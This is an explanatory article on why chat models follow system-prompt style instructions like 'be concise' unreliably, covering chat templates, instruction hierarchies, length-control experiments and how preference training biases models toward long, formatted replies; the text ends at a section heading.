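# Why language models follow system-prompt instructions such as "be concise" unreliably, and how chat training affects this

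## How a system prompt reaches the model and why the model obeys it at all

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation with a language model, with instructions that apply to every reply. A developer or the model's vendor usually writes it, and the person chatting usually doesn't see it. It can give the model a name, today's date, a list of subjects to avoid or a writing style. Chat models follow style instructions such as "be concise" or "no bullet points" unevenly, even though these look easy to follow. Sometimes they ignore the instruction, sometimes they follow it for only a few replies, and sometimes they follow it so strictly that the answer gets worse.

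Even companies that train their own models use the system prompt to ask for short replies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the system prompt of its chat apps. The version in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude keeps its responses "focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person". Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared this prompt with the one for the previous model, Fable 5, and found that the line is new. Anthropic could have tried to make short replies a habit when it trained Fable 5.1, but whether or not it did, it also asked for them in the prompt.

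### A chat is one sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the short definition: the model assigns probabilities to text, and from the tokens so far it predicts the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Write x for everything that precedes the reply and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the reply's own tokens. The probability of the whole reply is then

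p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The system prompt is part of the input x, and it affects the reply only by changing the probabilities of the possible next tokens. At every step, one of these is a special token that ends the reply. A model that writes briefly does so partly by giving this end token a high probability early.

A model's context is all the text it can read when it writes its next token. The maximum size of the context is called the context window. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, context windows range from the low hundreds of thousands of tokens to one million, depending on the model. The model keeps no memory of previous turns, so the software resends the earlier messages each time, including the model's own replies.

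Developers supply a list of messages, each with a role: system for standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. A chat template, a fixed format with special marker tokens, then turns the list into one sequence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, stresses in its *Chat templates* documentation that this does not change how the model works, and that every such model, chat-trained or not, continues a sequence of tokens.

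Take a chat with two messages, the system prompt "Be concise." and the question "Why is the sky blue?". In the format that Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lays down for the company's open Gemma 4 models, the sequence runs as follows, with the markers described in words and the line breaks left out:

> *(a turn opens)* system Be concise. *(the turn closes)* *(a turn opens)* user Why is the sky blue? *(the turn closes)* *(a turn opens)* model

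The input ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and whatever the model appends is the reply. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The markers are tokens with reserved numbers. In Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, number 200006 begins a message, 200008 separates its header from its content and 200007 ends it (OpenAI, 2025). The words between the markers are ordinary text, made of the same tokens they would be in a novel. Earlier Gemma models show that an instruction can work without a system slot. Google trained them with only two roles, user and model, and its *Gemma formatting and system instructions* tells developers to put any standing instruction at the top of the first user message. In its example, "Only reply like a pirate" comes before a question, and the sample reply is in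 pirate English.

The markers still matter, but only because the model was trained with them. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, but they use different markers, and Hugging Face says that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

No separate program enforces a system-prompt instruction such as "be concise." OpenAI writes that for structured output, where a developer wants replies in an exact data format, putting the format into the prompt only influences the model. Guaranteeing it requires a program that applies a formal grammar while the model generates, ruling out every token that would break the format. "Concise" has no formal grammar, so a prompt asking for concision can only influence the model.

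### Several authors write the instructions

An instruction such as "be concise" is seldom the only text in the model's context, which can include text from the vendor and the developer, the user's saved preferences, and the conversation itself.

OpenAI's Harmony format has separate system and developer messages. The system message contains the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do. The developer message comes below it and contains what most people call the system prompt. When instructions conflict, the specification ranks system above developer and developer above user. The model has to learn this ranking in training.

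In the Claude apps, the vendor's layer is long. Fable 5.1's published prompt runs to thousands of words on child safety, song lyrics, mental health, political balance and much else, and the request for brevity is one line in it. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, the model said that blocks for memory, web search, file creation and other features follow the core prompt. The model's account of its own context is decent evidence, though weaker than a document from Anthropic. Users can then add preferences on tone and formatting, or choose a writing style. In long conversations, Anthropic may also append a reminder to the user's message, which, according to the prompt, "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations". The reminder suggests that instructions at the top don't reliably hold by themselves. Anthropic has also added system messages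 for developers that apply to a single turn, a feature still in beta.

The published prompts apply to Claude's web and mobile apps but not to the programming interface, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the 2025 version of the same documentation. A developer who calls Claude through that interface therefore starts without them. "Be concise" may be the whole system prompt in one product and a small part of a long prompt in another, which is one reason to be careful when applying a result from a test with a minimal prompt to a finished app.

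The layers need not agree, and neither do the lines within one layer. Fable 5.1's prompt returns to brevity several times:

- A request for an explanation gets a high-level summary, unless the person asks for depth.
- A few sentences will do for simple questions.
- After using tools, Claude gives the answer in one or two sentences.
- The very last line of the prompt is "Claude's outputs are reasonably concise."

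Yet the same text has Claude balance "a dense comprehensive answer" against the reader's need to scan it quickly. On contested political or moral questions, it lets Claude decline a request for a one-word answer and explain why a short answer would not suit the question. If the user has also saved a preference for thorough answers, the model has to account for all of these instructions in one reply, and nothing in the sequence forces that reply to be a particular length.

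### What training adds

Before chat training, a language model is a base model, which has learned only to predict how text continues and may not answer a question. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives an example: a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and similar questions. Its training text includes lists of questions, and the prompt looks like the start of one.

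A base model can still behave a little like an assistant if the text before its output looks like a dialogue. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes putting the request in the user's part of a written dialogue, so that the model completes the assistant's part as it would any character's lines. "Be concise." would act on a base model much as a stage direction does. In documents, short speeches tend to follow such a line, though the pattern is weak, so the line would make a short speech somewhat more likely.

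Post-training, all the training that comes after this point, turns the regularity into a habit. The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example conversations, puts them into the chat template and trains the model to imitate the replies. This changes all of the model's parameters, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains, and skews its next-token probabilities towards following instructions. The quantity to minimise is the same as in the original training,

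loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

but the sum now covers only the tokens of the reply. The RLHF Book calls this prompt masking. The model gets no practice at writing system prompts or questions, only at writing what should come after them. It follows that a model learns what "be concise" asks for to the extent that its examples pair such requests with replies that honour them. If most examples carry no system prompt, or carry one that makes no difference to the reply, the lesson is thinner.

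A language model has to learn even when to stop. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, readers train a small base model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on human-written chats. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers properly.

Imitation shows the model good replies but not which of two decent replies is better. Preference training adds that information by having people or AI judges compare replies to the same prompt. In the classic version, a second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts the judges' choices. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable, while a constraint keeps the model from changing so much that it can no longer write fluently. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative,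 skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods move the model towards the kinds of replies the judges preferred, which are often the longer ones.

The third stage replaces the judge with a program. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts a model has trained on, documents a recipe that uses all three stages in this order. In the last stage, a rule-based checker gives each reply a pass-or-fail reward. The checker might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or test whether the reply meets an explicit constraint in the instruction. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, writes that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and the last stage teaches judgment against a program.

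A program can count the words in a reply, but it can't decide whether the reply is concise. This stage can therefore directly reward a model for following "at most 100 words", but it can affect how the model follows "be concise" only if training on instructions that a program can test carries over. How far it carries over is a question for experiments.

### A learned tendency among others

Training makes a model more likely to obey its system prompt and gives it other tendencies in the same way. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley describe the precedence of system messages as "not directly programmed but learned". They add that models frequently fail to follow the system prompt even when nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

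One test illustrates that models follow system prompts from learned habit rather than an enforced rule. Researchers took an existing benchmark in which a user message contains a task and up to three checkable constraints, and moved the constraints, unchanged, into the system message. If software enforced the instructions, this move would make no difference. But models that could satisfy a constraint in the user message did not always satisfy it in the system message, though specific training could improve this. The models tested are old by now, so their pass rates are a poor guide to Fable 5.1's, but current models acquire the behaviour by the same general route.

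When Fable 5.1 has answered a question and could stop, the system prompt's request for brevity makes the end marker more likely as the next token. Habits from post-training may also make that token more likely to begin another caveat, another example or an offer of further help. Labs use system prompts to correct habits that training left behind. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) interprets the line telling Claude to avoid the word "honestly" as one such correction, for a habit that was either hard to train out or reported too late to fix in training.

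The contest can end in four ways, which are worth keeping apart because they have different causes and different cures.

A model may ignore an instruction such as "be concise" and write a reply as long as it would have written without the instruction. Nobody can tell this from the reply alone. A 200-word reply suggests the model obeyed if it would otherwise have written 400 words, but not if it would have written 200 anyway. The reply has to be compared with the model's default style, meaning the length, format and tone it uses when no instruction specifies them.

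A model may follow an instruction such as "be concise" at first, then drift back to its default length in later replies. Sometimes this happens because the instruction is no longer in the context. OpenAI's interface has an "instructions" setting that covers only the current request. If a developer links a new request to the previous response without sending the instructions again, the model does not receive them, as OpenAI notes. In harder cases, the instruction is still in the context but has less effect than it had ten turns earlier.

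It may be obeyed as meant: the reply is shorter and still contains what the reader needed.

A model may also over-apply an instruction, following it where its author would not have wanted it or more strongly than intended. The prompt for Fable 5 included a rule that Claude should keep bullet points out of reports and explanations unless the person asked for a list. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and its sibling Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs, and partly blames the rule, which came without a reason. This is one reader's judgement, and the same models were not tested without the rule. Still, the example shows why counting is not enough to detect over-application. A program that checked for bullet points would pass those paragraphs, just as a word counter would pass a short answer that left out the one warning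 the reader needed.

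## What a request for brevity changes in the answer

When an instruction states a limit, such as "at most 100 words", the natural measure of adherence is the pass rate, the share of replies that stay within the limit. "Be concise" states no limit, so the yardstick is the default style, measured by running the same questions without the instruction:

length ratio = average length with the instruction ÷ average default length

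A ratio of 1 means that the instruction did nothing, and a ratio of 0.6 means that it made replies 40% shorter.

The two measures can disagree badly. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?". With no length instruction, Kimi K3 averaged 441 words, GPT-4o 268 and Grok 4 181. Suppose a developer adds "be concise" to Kimi K3's system prompt and the replies shrink by 40%, to about 265 words. The ratio is 0.6, a large effect. But the reader never sees the 441-word version, only an answer about as long as GPT-4o's with no length instruction and nearly 50% longer than Grok 4's. A reader who expected a 100-word paragraph will conclude that the model ignored the instruction, and the pass rate against that unstated limit may well be zero.

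The pass rate is also crude. Under a 100-word limit, a 101-word reply and a 1,000-word reply count as the same failure. The ratio can't show whether the shorter reply is short enough, and it depends on the model as much as on the wording. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction cut large models' replies by 60% and small models' by 15%.

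### What "concise" leaves open

"Be concise" is hard to satisfy partly because the right length depends on the question. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tried to determine that length for 304 prompts that need very little text. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, then counted how many extra characters each of 76 models used. They gave the models no system prompt, so the counts describe default style. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". Gemini 3 Pro also gave the planet's mass, diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside.

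The surplus varied more than tenfold between models, and within a single model it varied with the type of request. GPT-5.2 typically added 190 characters when the user's message was empty or unclear ("help", "it doesn't work"), about 50 to a factual answer and 21 to a one-line command. Grok 4 Fast added about 150 characters to a factual answer and almost none to a command. A model therefore can't follow "be concise" by removing a fixed proportion of every answer. Grok 4 Fast would have to cut most of the text around the name of a capital city and leave a shell command unchanged.

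Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped any prompt on which their reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer, so only the easy cases remained. Most questions people ask a chat model, such as how a mortgage works or whether to see a doctor, would probably have been rewritten or dropped.

An instruction such as "be concise" also doesn't specify what to cut. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled each span of text in 500 replies to mostly factual questions. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, helpful extra information 21%, explanation 11.5%, and pleasantries and offers of more help 5%. Another 18% was irrelevant to the question, in large part because a few small, now old models rambled. Few readers would miss the pleasantries, but readers differ on whether the extra information is useful. When the researchers instead told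 models to give only the minimal answer, replies became up to 88% shorter. That prompt doesn't set a numerical limit either, but it specifies which part of the reply to keep.

When a request for brevity gives neither a length nor a list of what to cut, the model uses its own default. *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) gives two examples in which GPT-4o-mini described a photograph, once after a plain request and once with "Be as concise as possible" added. For a photograph of a living room, the plain request produced 118 words in nine sentences. The concise version had 98 words in eight sentences and covered the same items in the same order: blinds, chairs, table, bookshelf, floor, camera, walls. A person had captioned the same photograph "A den with a table, chairs and a tripod camera." For a photograph of a man eating a hot dog, the added instruction shortened the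 description from 72 words to 54.

The model's reply was 17% shorter than its default in one case and 25% shorter in the other. Each was a trimmed version of what it would have written anyway, as one would expect if the instruction only shifts probabilities that training has already set. Two examples can't establish the typical size of the cut, but someone reading the 98-word description would be unlikely to guess that the prompt had asked for the greatest possible concision.

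### Vague words and numbers

In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind systematically tested which changes to a prompt produce a short reply. They started with 100 how-to questions, such as "How to cook an omelette?". A language model proposed small edits to each question, each adding, removing or replacing one idea. A program then checked whether the answer to the edited question had fewer than 50 words. The researchers told the editing model that the aim was to enforce a word limit, but not what the limit was. From about 2,500 edits, the editing model then listed which strategies worked and which didn't for each of seven target models.

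Every list included words like "brief" and "concise", used alone, among the failures because they were too vague to change length dependably. Low, exact word counts worked, as did some structural limits, such as a single sentence or paragraph. High ceilings of 100 or 200 words mostly failed, and the explanation given in the lists was that a ceiling close to the model's natural length has no effect. When the lists guided the edits, the success rate on new questions rose from 30% to 93% for GPT-5 mini and from 30% to 49% for GPT-4o.

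However, the program counts any reply of 50 words or more as a failure. It would record a failure if "be brief" cut an omelette recipe from 300 words to 120, or if a model told to stay under 100 words obeyed by writing 90. The experiment therefore supports the claim that vague words don't reliably bring a reply under 50 words, but it can't show that they leave the length unchanged. The lists are also a language model's summaries of the data, and those printed for GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano are identical, so at most six of the seven are independent.

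Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan provide better evidence of what a numeric length limit does, because they measured reply length directly under several limits. Each figure below is the average word count across 28 questions, with five replies to each question.

| Model | No limit | Limit 50 | Limit 100 | Limit 200 | Limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 96 | 190 | 732 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 94 | 190 | 881 |
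| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 393 | 42 | 88 | 146 | 612 |
| GLM-5.2 | 382 | 44 | 92 | 168 | 587 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 373 | 43 | 86 | 163 | 571 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 317 | 41 | 83 | 143 | 442 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 92 | 185 | 504 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 63 | 107 | 280 |

For limits of up to 200 words, most models' replies average just under the limit. With a 100-word limit, Kimi K3's length ratio is 0.22, a much larger reduction than "concise" produced in the image descriptions. These are averages, so they don't show how many replies stayed within the limit. With a mean of 49 words and a limit of 50, a fair number of replies could have gone over.

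More surprisingly, loose limits also changed the length of replies in these data, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the prompt's author wanted. A limit of 1,000 words is more than twice any model's default, yet every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under it as with no limit. Grok 4's default of 181 words already fits under a 200-word limit, but that limit cut its replies to 107 words. The number most likely works more as a hint about how long an answer the user expects than as a boundary. Adding "no more than 1,000 words" to a system prompt to shorten the longest replies may therefore lengthen all the others.

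The models in that table came with general-purpose control. Specialised training can produce control that looks just as good but transfers less well. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images, to describe a photograph in one sentence of either 10–14 or 20–24 words. After training, more than 95% of the descriptions were within two words of the requested range. The researchers then asked for 15–20 or 30–40 words and allowed several sentences. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, still hit the range 81% of the time, while the largest, with 32 billion, hit it 17% of the time.

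The pass rate exaggerates this drop. The large model's median reply was 25 words where the prompt asked for 15–20, and 43 where it asked for 30–40, so it was responding to the instruction but overshooting by a few words. The second test also dropped the two-word tolerance and used new photographs and new wording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. The training still helped a little, since the same model had passed only 7% of the time under the new instructions before any special training. But the model seems not to have learned when to stop. At an earlier stage of the training, 253 of its descriptions overran the longer range, and 232 of those would have had the right word count and sentence count if they had ended at an earlier sentence.

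A numeric limit also changes which information the answer keeps. Kapur and colleagues compared how specific descriptions of 5,000 photographs were under the instructions "Be as concise as possible" and "Don't exceed 200 characters". They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to rank all 5,000 photographs by how well they fit each description. The correct photograph ranks first if the description fits only that one, but ranks poorly if the description is as vague as "a man outdoors", which fits hundreds.

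With the default descriptions, the right photograph ranked about eighth on average. Asking for concision improved the rank by about two places, even though the descriptions got shorter. At equal length, the right photograph ranked about ten places lower with descriptions written under a character limit than with the "concise" ones. The paper suggests, but does not test, that a hard limit leads to arbitrary cuts, whereas an open request lets the model keep the details that matter most. The effect is also small compared with the variation between photographs, GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and the longest descriptions were left out of the comparison because CLIP can read only 77 tokens. Still, the result suggests that a checkable limit isn't just a clearer version of "be concise". In the living-room example, the limit brought the description down to 37 words, a much bigger cut than "concise"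 made, and the second sentence is just a list of furniture. At about 230 characters, the description also exceeded the limit.

Most of these experiments put the length request in the same message as the question. Models sometimes fail to follow an instruction in the system message that they can follow in the user's message, so these figures are probably a best case for system-message instructions.

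### Aiming at a length without counting

The model writes tokens rather than words, and no part of the software counts either, so errors such as a 230-character description under a 200-character limit are to be expected. Yet the models in the table come within a few words of 50, so they must have some internal estimate of length.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, looked for information about reply length in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They fitted a regression to predict the length of the finished reply from the hidden state at its first token. The regression failed in the early layers but began to work around the tenth, so the network has something like a plan for the reply's length before it has written a sentence. At the last token, the length of the text could be read from the hidden state as early as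 the second layer, so the network also has something like a running total by the end.

Such a regression shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it. If the test prompts stated a target length, as the training prompts did, the regression may also partly have picked up the requested length. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) gives some independent support, as it found early traces of other features of a reply, such as which animal a story would be about. These traces were clear at the start, fainter in the middle and clear again towards the end. However, the models were poor at reporting whatever length estimate they had. When the experimenters asked them outright how long their replies would be, the answers were inaccurate, and those from models without chat training had almost no relation to the real lengths.

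*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) had three small models estimate the length of text they had written, and their errors rose steadily with the true length. Llama 3.1 8B was much better at counting words than tokens, and it also kept to word limits better than to token limits. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained four small models only to count the words in a text. This barely changed the models' ability to write to a requested length, with one score going from 46.0 to 46.8 and another from 40.9 to 40.7, which suggests that poor counting isn't the whole problem. Counting practice did help when it was followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for landing near the target length. Those models scored about four points higher than models given the same reinforcement learning without counting practice.

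Benchmarks that measure output length show the same pattern. *LIFEBench* (2025) is the broadest. According to *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds on it, it combines 360 tasks with ten target lengths and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), for a total of 10,800 test items. *LIFEBench* found that models of the time followed length instructions unreliably, especially at long targets, where replies often stopped far short of the maximum length that vendors advertised. Similarly, *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models writing stories were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens but fell further short as the requested length grew.

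Models follow short length limits more easily than long ones, so low benchmark scores probably don't explain wordy chat replies. A model that averages 49 words under a 50-word limit can write a short answer. If the same model writes 250 words after "be concise", the cause is more likely to be how it interprets "concise" and its tendency to write longer answers by default than an inability to be brief.

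### Padding under uncertainty

Models sometimes run long even when the instruction is very clear. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions whose correct answer was at most three words long, and told them to answer "as concisely as possible", using a single phrase if they could. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4 was verbose in 50.4% of cases and Mistral 7B in three out of four. The best model, Llama 3 70B, was verbose in 13.6% of cases on average.

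The standard is strict, and some of the failures are trivial. Asked whether *Dracula* or *Pistacia*, two genera of plants, has more species, one model replied "Pistacia has more species", which repeats half the question and is wrong. Other failures are more revealing. Asked for the size of a dataset, a model wrote that it is very large. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes. The researchers sorted the padding into five types: repeating the question, listing several candidates, vagueness, needless detail and needless formatting. People give vague answers or list candidates when they are unsure, and the researchers named the behaviour "verbosity compensation" after human hesitation.

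Verbose replies were less accurate, by 27.6 percentage points on one set of questions about research papers. The scoring measured how much of the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which if anything favours longer replies. On all five datasets, verbose replies also had higher measured uncertainty, which roughly means that the model spread its probabilities over more alternatives.

Neither result proves that uncertainty causes the padding. A hard question could independently cause both a wrong answer and a long one, and the experiment didn't vary uncertainty while holding the question fixed. The models are also several generations old, though the accuracy gap didn't appear to shrink as models became more capable. If uncertainty does cause padding, that explains some of the unevenness users notice. The same "be concise" instruction would produce a short phrase on a question the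 model can answer and a hedged, padded reply on one it can't. Some of the extra words would also be informative. A list of three costumes is a bad answer, but the reader can infer from it that the model wasn't sure, which a confident "pig" would have hidden.

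## How preference training makes long, formatted answers the default

To follow an instruction such as "be concise", a chat model must depart from its default style, which preference training strongly shapes. The model learns from many choices between two replies, and a slight preference for the longer reply can greatly change how the model writes, even though no rule in the training requires long answers.

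### From choices to a score

The reward model gives each reply a score, r, that should predict which of two replies a judge will choose. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs.

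Judges' choices are recorded without their reasons. If a judge picked a reply that was both more accurate and longer, accuracy and length explain the choice equally well, and length is far easier to detect. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) described length as a shortcut of this kind in *Loose lips sink ships*. They scored 4,000 replies with a reward model trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the scores rose strongly with length. Their plot of scores against length can't show how many of the longer replies were also better. Length bias is only the part of the effect that remains when quality is the same.

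One remedy relies on length being easy to learn. It trains the reward model together with a much smaller model, whose input is scrambled with noise so that it can learn little except length. The small model accounts for the part of the preferences that length explains, and the large model accounts for the rest. The small model is then discarded.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. A reward model compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. Surface traits that correlated with approval survive this compression, and the survey lists verbosity and formatting among them.

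### From a score to a habit

The developer then trains the chat model towards high scores while keeping it close to its starting point. The quantity to maximise has two parts:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage. β sets how heavily training penalizes this distance relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

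This objective has an exact solution. The trained model's probability for a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(r / β). For any two replies to the same prompt, it follows that

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

In an example with illustrative numbers, the system prompt says "be concise", and the model can write a short reply or an equally good long one. The long reply scores 0.8 higher, so by the Bradley–Terry formula judges would prefer it 69% of the time. Before training, the model follows the instruction 75% of the time, so the odds of the short reply are 3 to 1. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the long reply by exp(0.8 / 0.5), or about 4.95. The odds of the short reply fall from 3 to about 0.61, so the model now follows the instruction about 38% of the time.

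This happens because the reward model in the example has not learned to score long replies lower when the prompt says "be concise". A reward model can learn this exception while still scoring long replies higher in general, because it receives the prompt as well as the reply. The table shows how often the language model in the example would follow the instruction after training in three cases, again starting from 75%.

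| Effect of "be concise" on the reward model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the long reply still scores 0.8 higher | 57% | 38% | 0.1% |
| Cancels the length bias: equal scores | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reverses it: the short reply scores 0.8 higher | 87% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The same training can therefore make a model stop obeying an instruction or obey it almost every time, depending on what the reward model has learned about that instruction. The formula describes the end point of training, but real runs stop before they reach it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*).

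To learn when to prefer shorter replies, a reward model needs comparisons in which the prompt asked for brevity and the judge chose the shorter reply. Current models seem to have learned this for numeric limits, since they follow short word limits closely. "Be concise" is harder to learn from judges' choices because picking a longer, slightly more informative reply despite that instruction isn't an obvious mistake, as picking a 200-word reply under a 50-word limit would be.

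### What people and AI judges reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings that about 1,400 people gave to replies from 21 models in late 2023. Each person saw up to four replies to the same prompt and rated them from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features measured, length was the most strongly associated with the rating. After adjusting for which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, and one with more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher.

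The replies were short by today's standards, with a median of 57 words. In written comments, 24% of these people asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because the program that sorted the comments missed most of the indirect requests. Longer replies in this dataset were surely rewarded partly because they included enough detail.

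In the same data, people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length roughly no weight, as in the middle row of the table, but this is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error. Comments written after a conversation also showed no detectable link with the ratings in that conversation, and none of this tested an instruction placed in the prompt. If the same pattern holds for prompts, a reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to stop rewarding length after "be concise" without learning to reward brevity.

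More recent votes come from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes on 116 models. The median reply was 691 tokens long. After allowing for formatting, vocabulary and the models' general strength, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into one of 52 to 48. People seem to reward length mostly until an answer is long enough, since a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter replies but by only 6.3% among longer ones.

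Developers often use AI judges in place of people. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter answer, at −0.12. All five are older models now, but their scores show that AI judges don't all prefer long answers. Two developers who use the same recipe with different judges could therefore end up with chat models whose default answer lengths are quite different.

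### How a slight lean grows

Early experiments showed that training can greatly magnify such preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the full procedure on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in three settings: questions answered from the web, technical questions and general dialogue. On the web questions, the average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers also measured how much the reward had risen among replies of similar length. These increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward on the web questions, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions.

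Next, the researchers replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to replies near a target, such as 156 tokens for the web questions. Simulated judges compared the resulting models with the starting model.

| Setting | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% |
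| Dialogue | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length reproduced most of the measured benefit of preference training. Any bias toward long answers in the simulated judges, which were themselves OpenAI models, can't fully explain this result. On the web questions, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained with the learned reward. When the researchers took eight replies from the starting model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to add descriptive content to write more.

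Direct preference optimization, the method that skips the reward model, has the same problem. It starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, this gives

r = β × log(trained model's probability of the reply ÷ starting model's probability)

When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels because both replies answer the same prompt. The developer can then train the chat model directly on the resulting loss. The chat model serves as its own reward model, so training directly shifts its writing toward whatever most easily explains the judges' choices.

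*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each of two sets of human choices. The preferred replies were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the first set and 8% longer in the second, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average. Many of these answers were longer than almost anything in the data. Smaller values of β also produced longer replies, as the odds formula predicts.

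The formula also shows why a small preference can have a large effect. The 8.3% higher odds from the French votes correspond to a score difference of only 0.08. With β = 0.05, one of the values that Park and colleagues tried, exp(0.08 / 0.05) is about 4.95, the same factor as in the worked example. A 52-to-48 preference could then have as much effect as the 69-to-31 preference did there. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores for each extra hundred words, it may also keep doing so at lengths that no judge ever compared.

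Park and colleagues countered this by lowering the reward by a fixed amount, α, for every token. Their models then stayed much closer to the starting model's length. They also won up to 20% more often, as judged by GPT-4, than models held to a similar length by a large β. Much of the extra length was therefore not needed for quality.

All these models were small and are now old, and both papers measured how long replies became when nobody had asked for brevity. The papers are good evidence that preference training can lengthen default replies. The claim that it also weakens compliance with "be concise" is inferred from the odds formula, and holds only where the reward model doesn't account for the instruction.

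### Bold text, lists and headings

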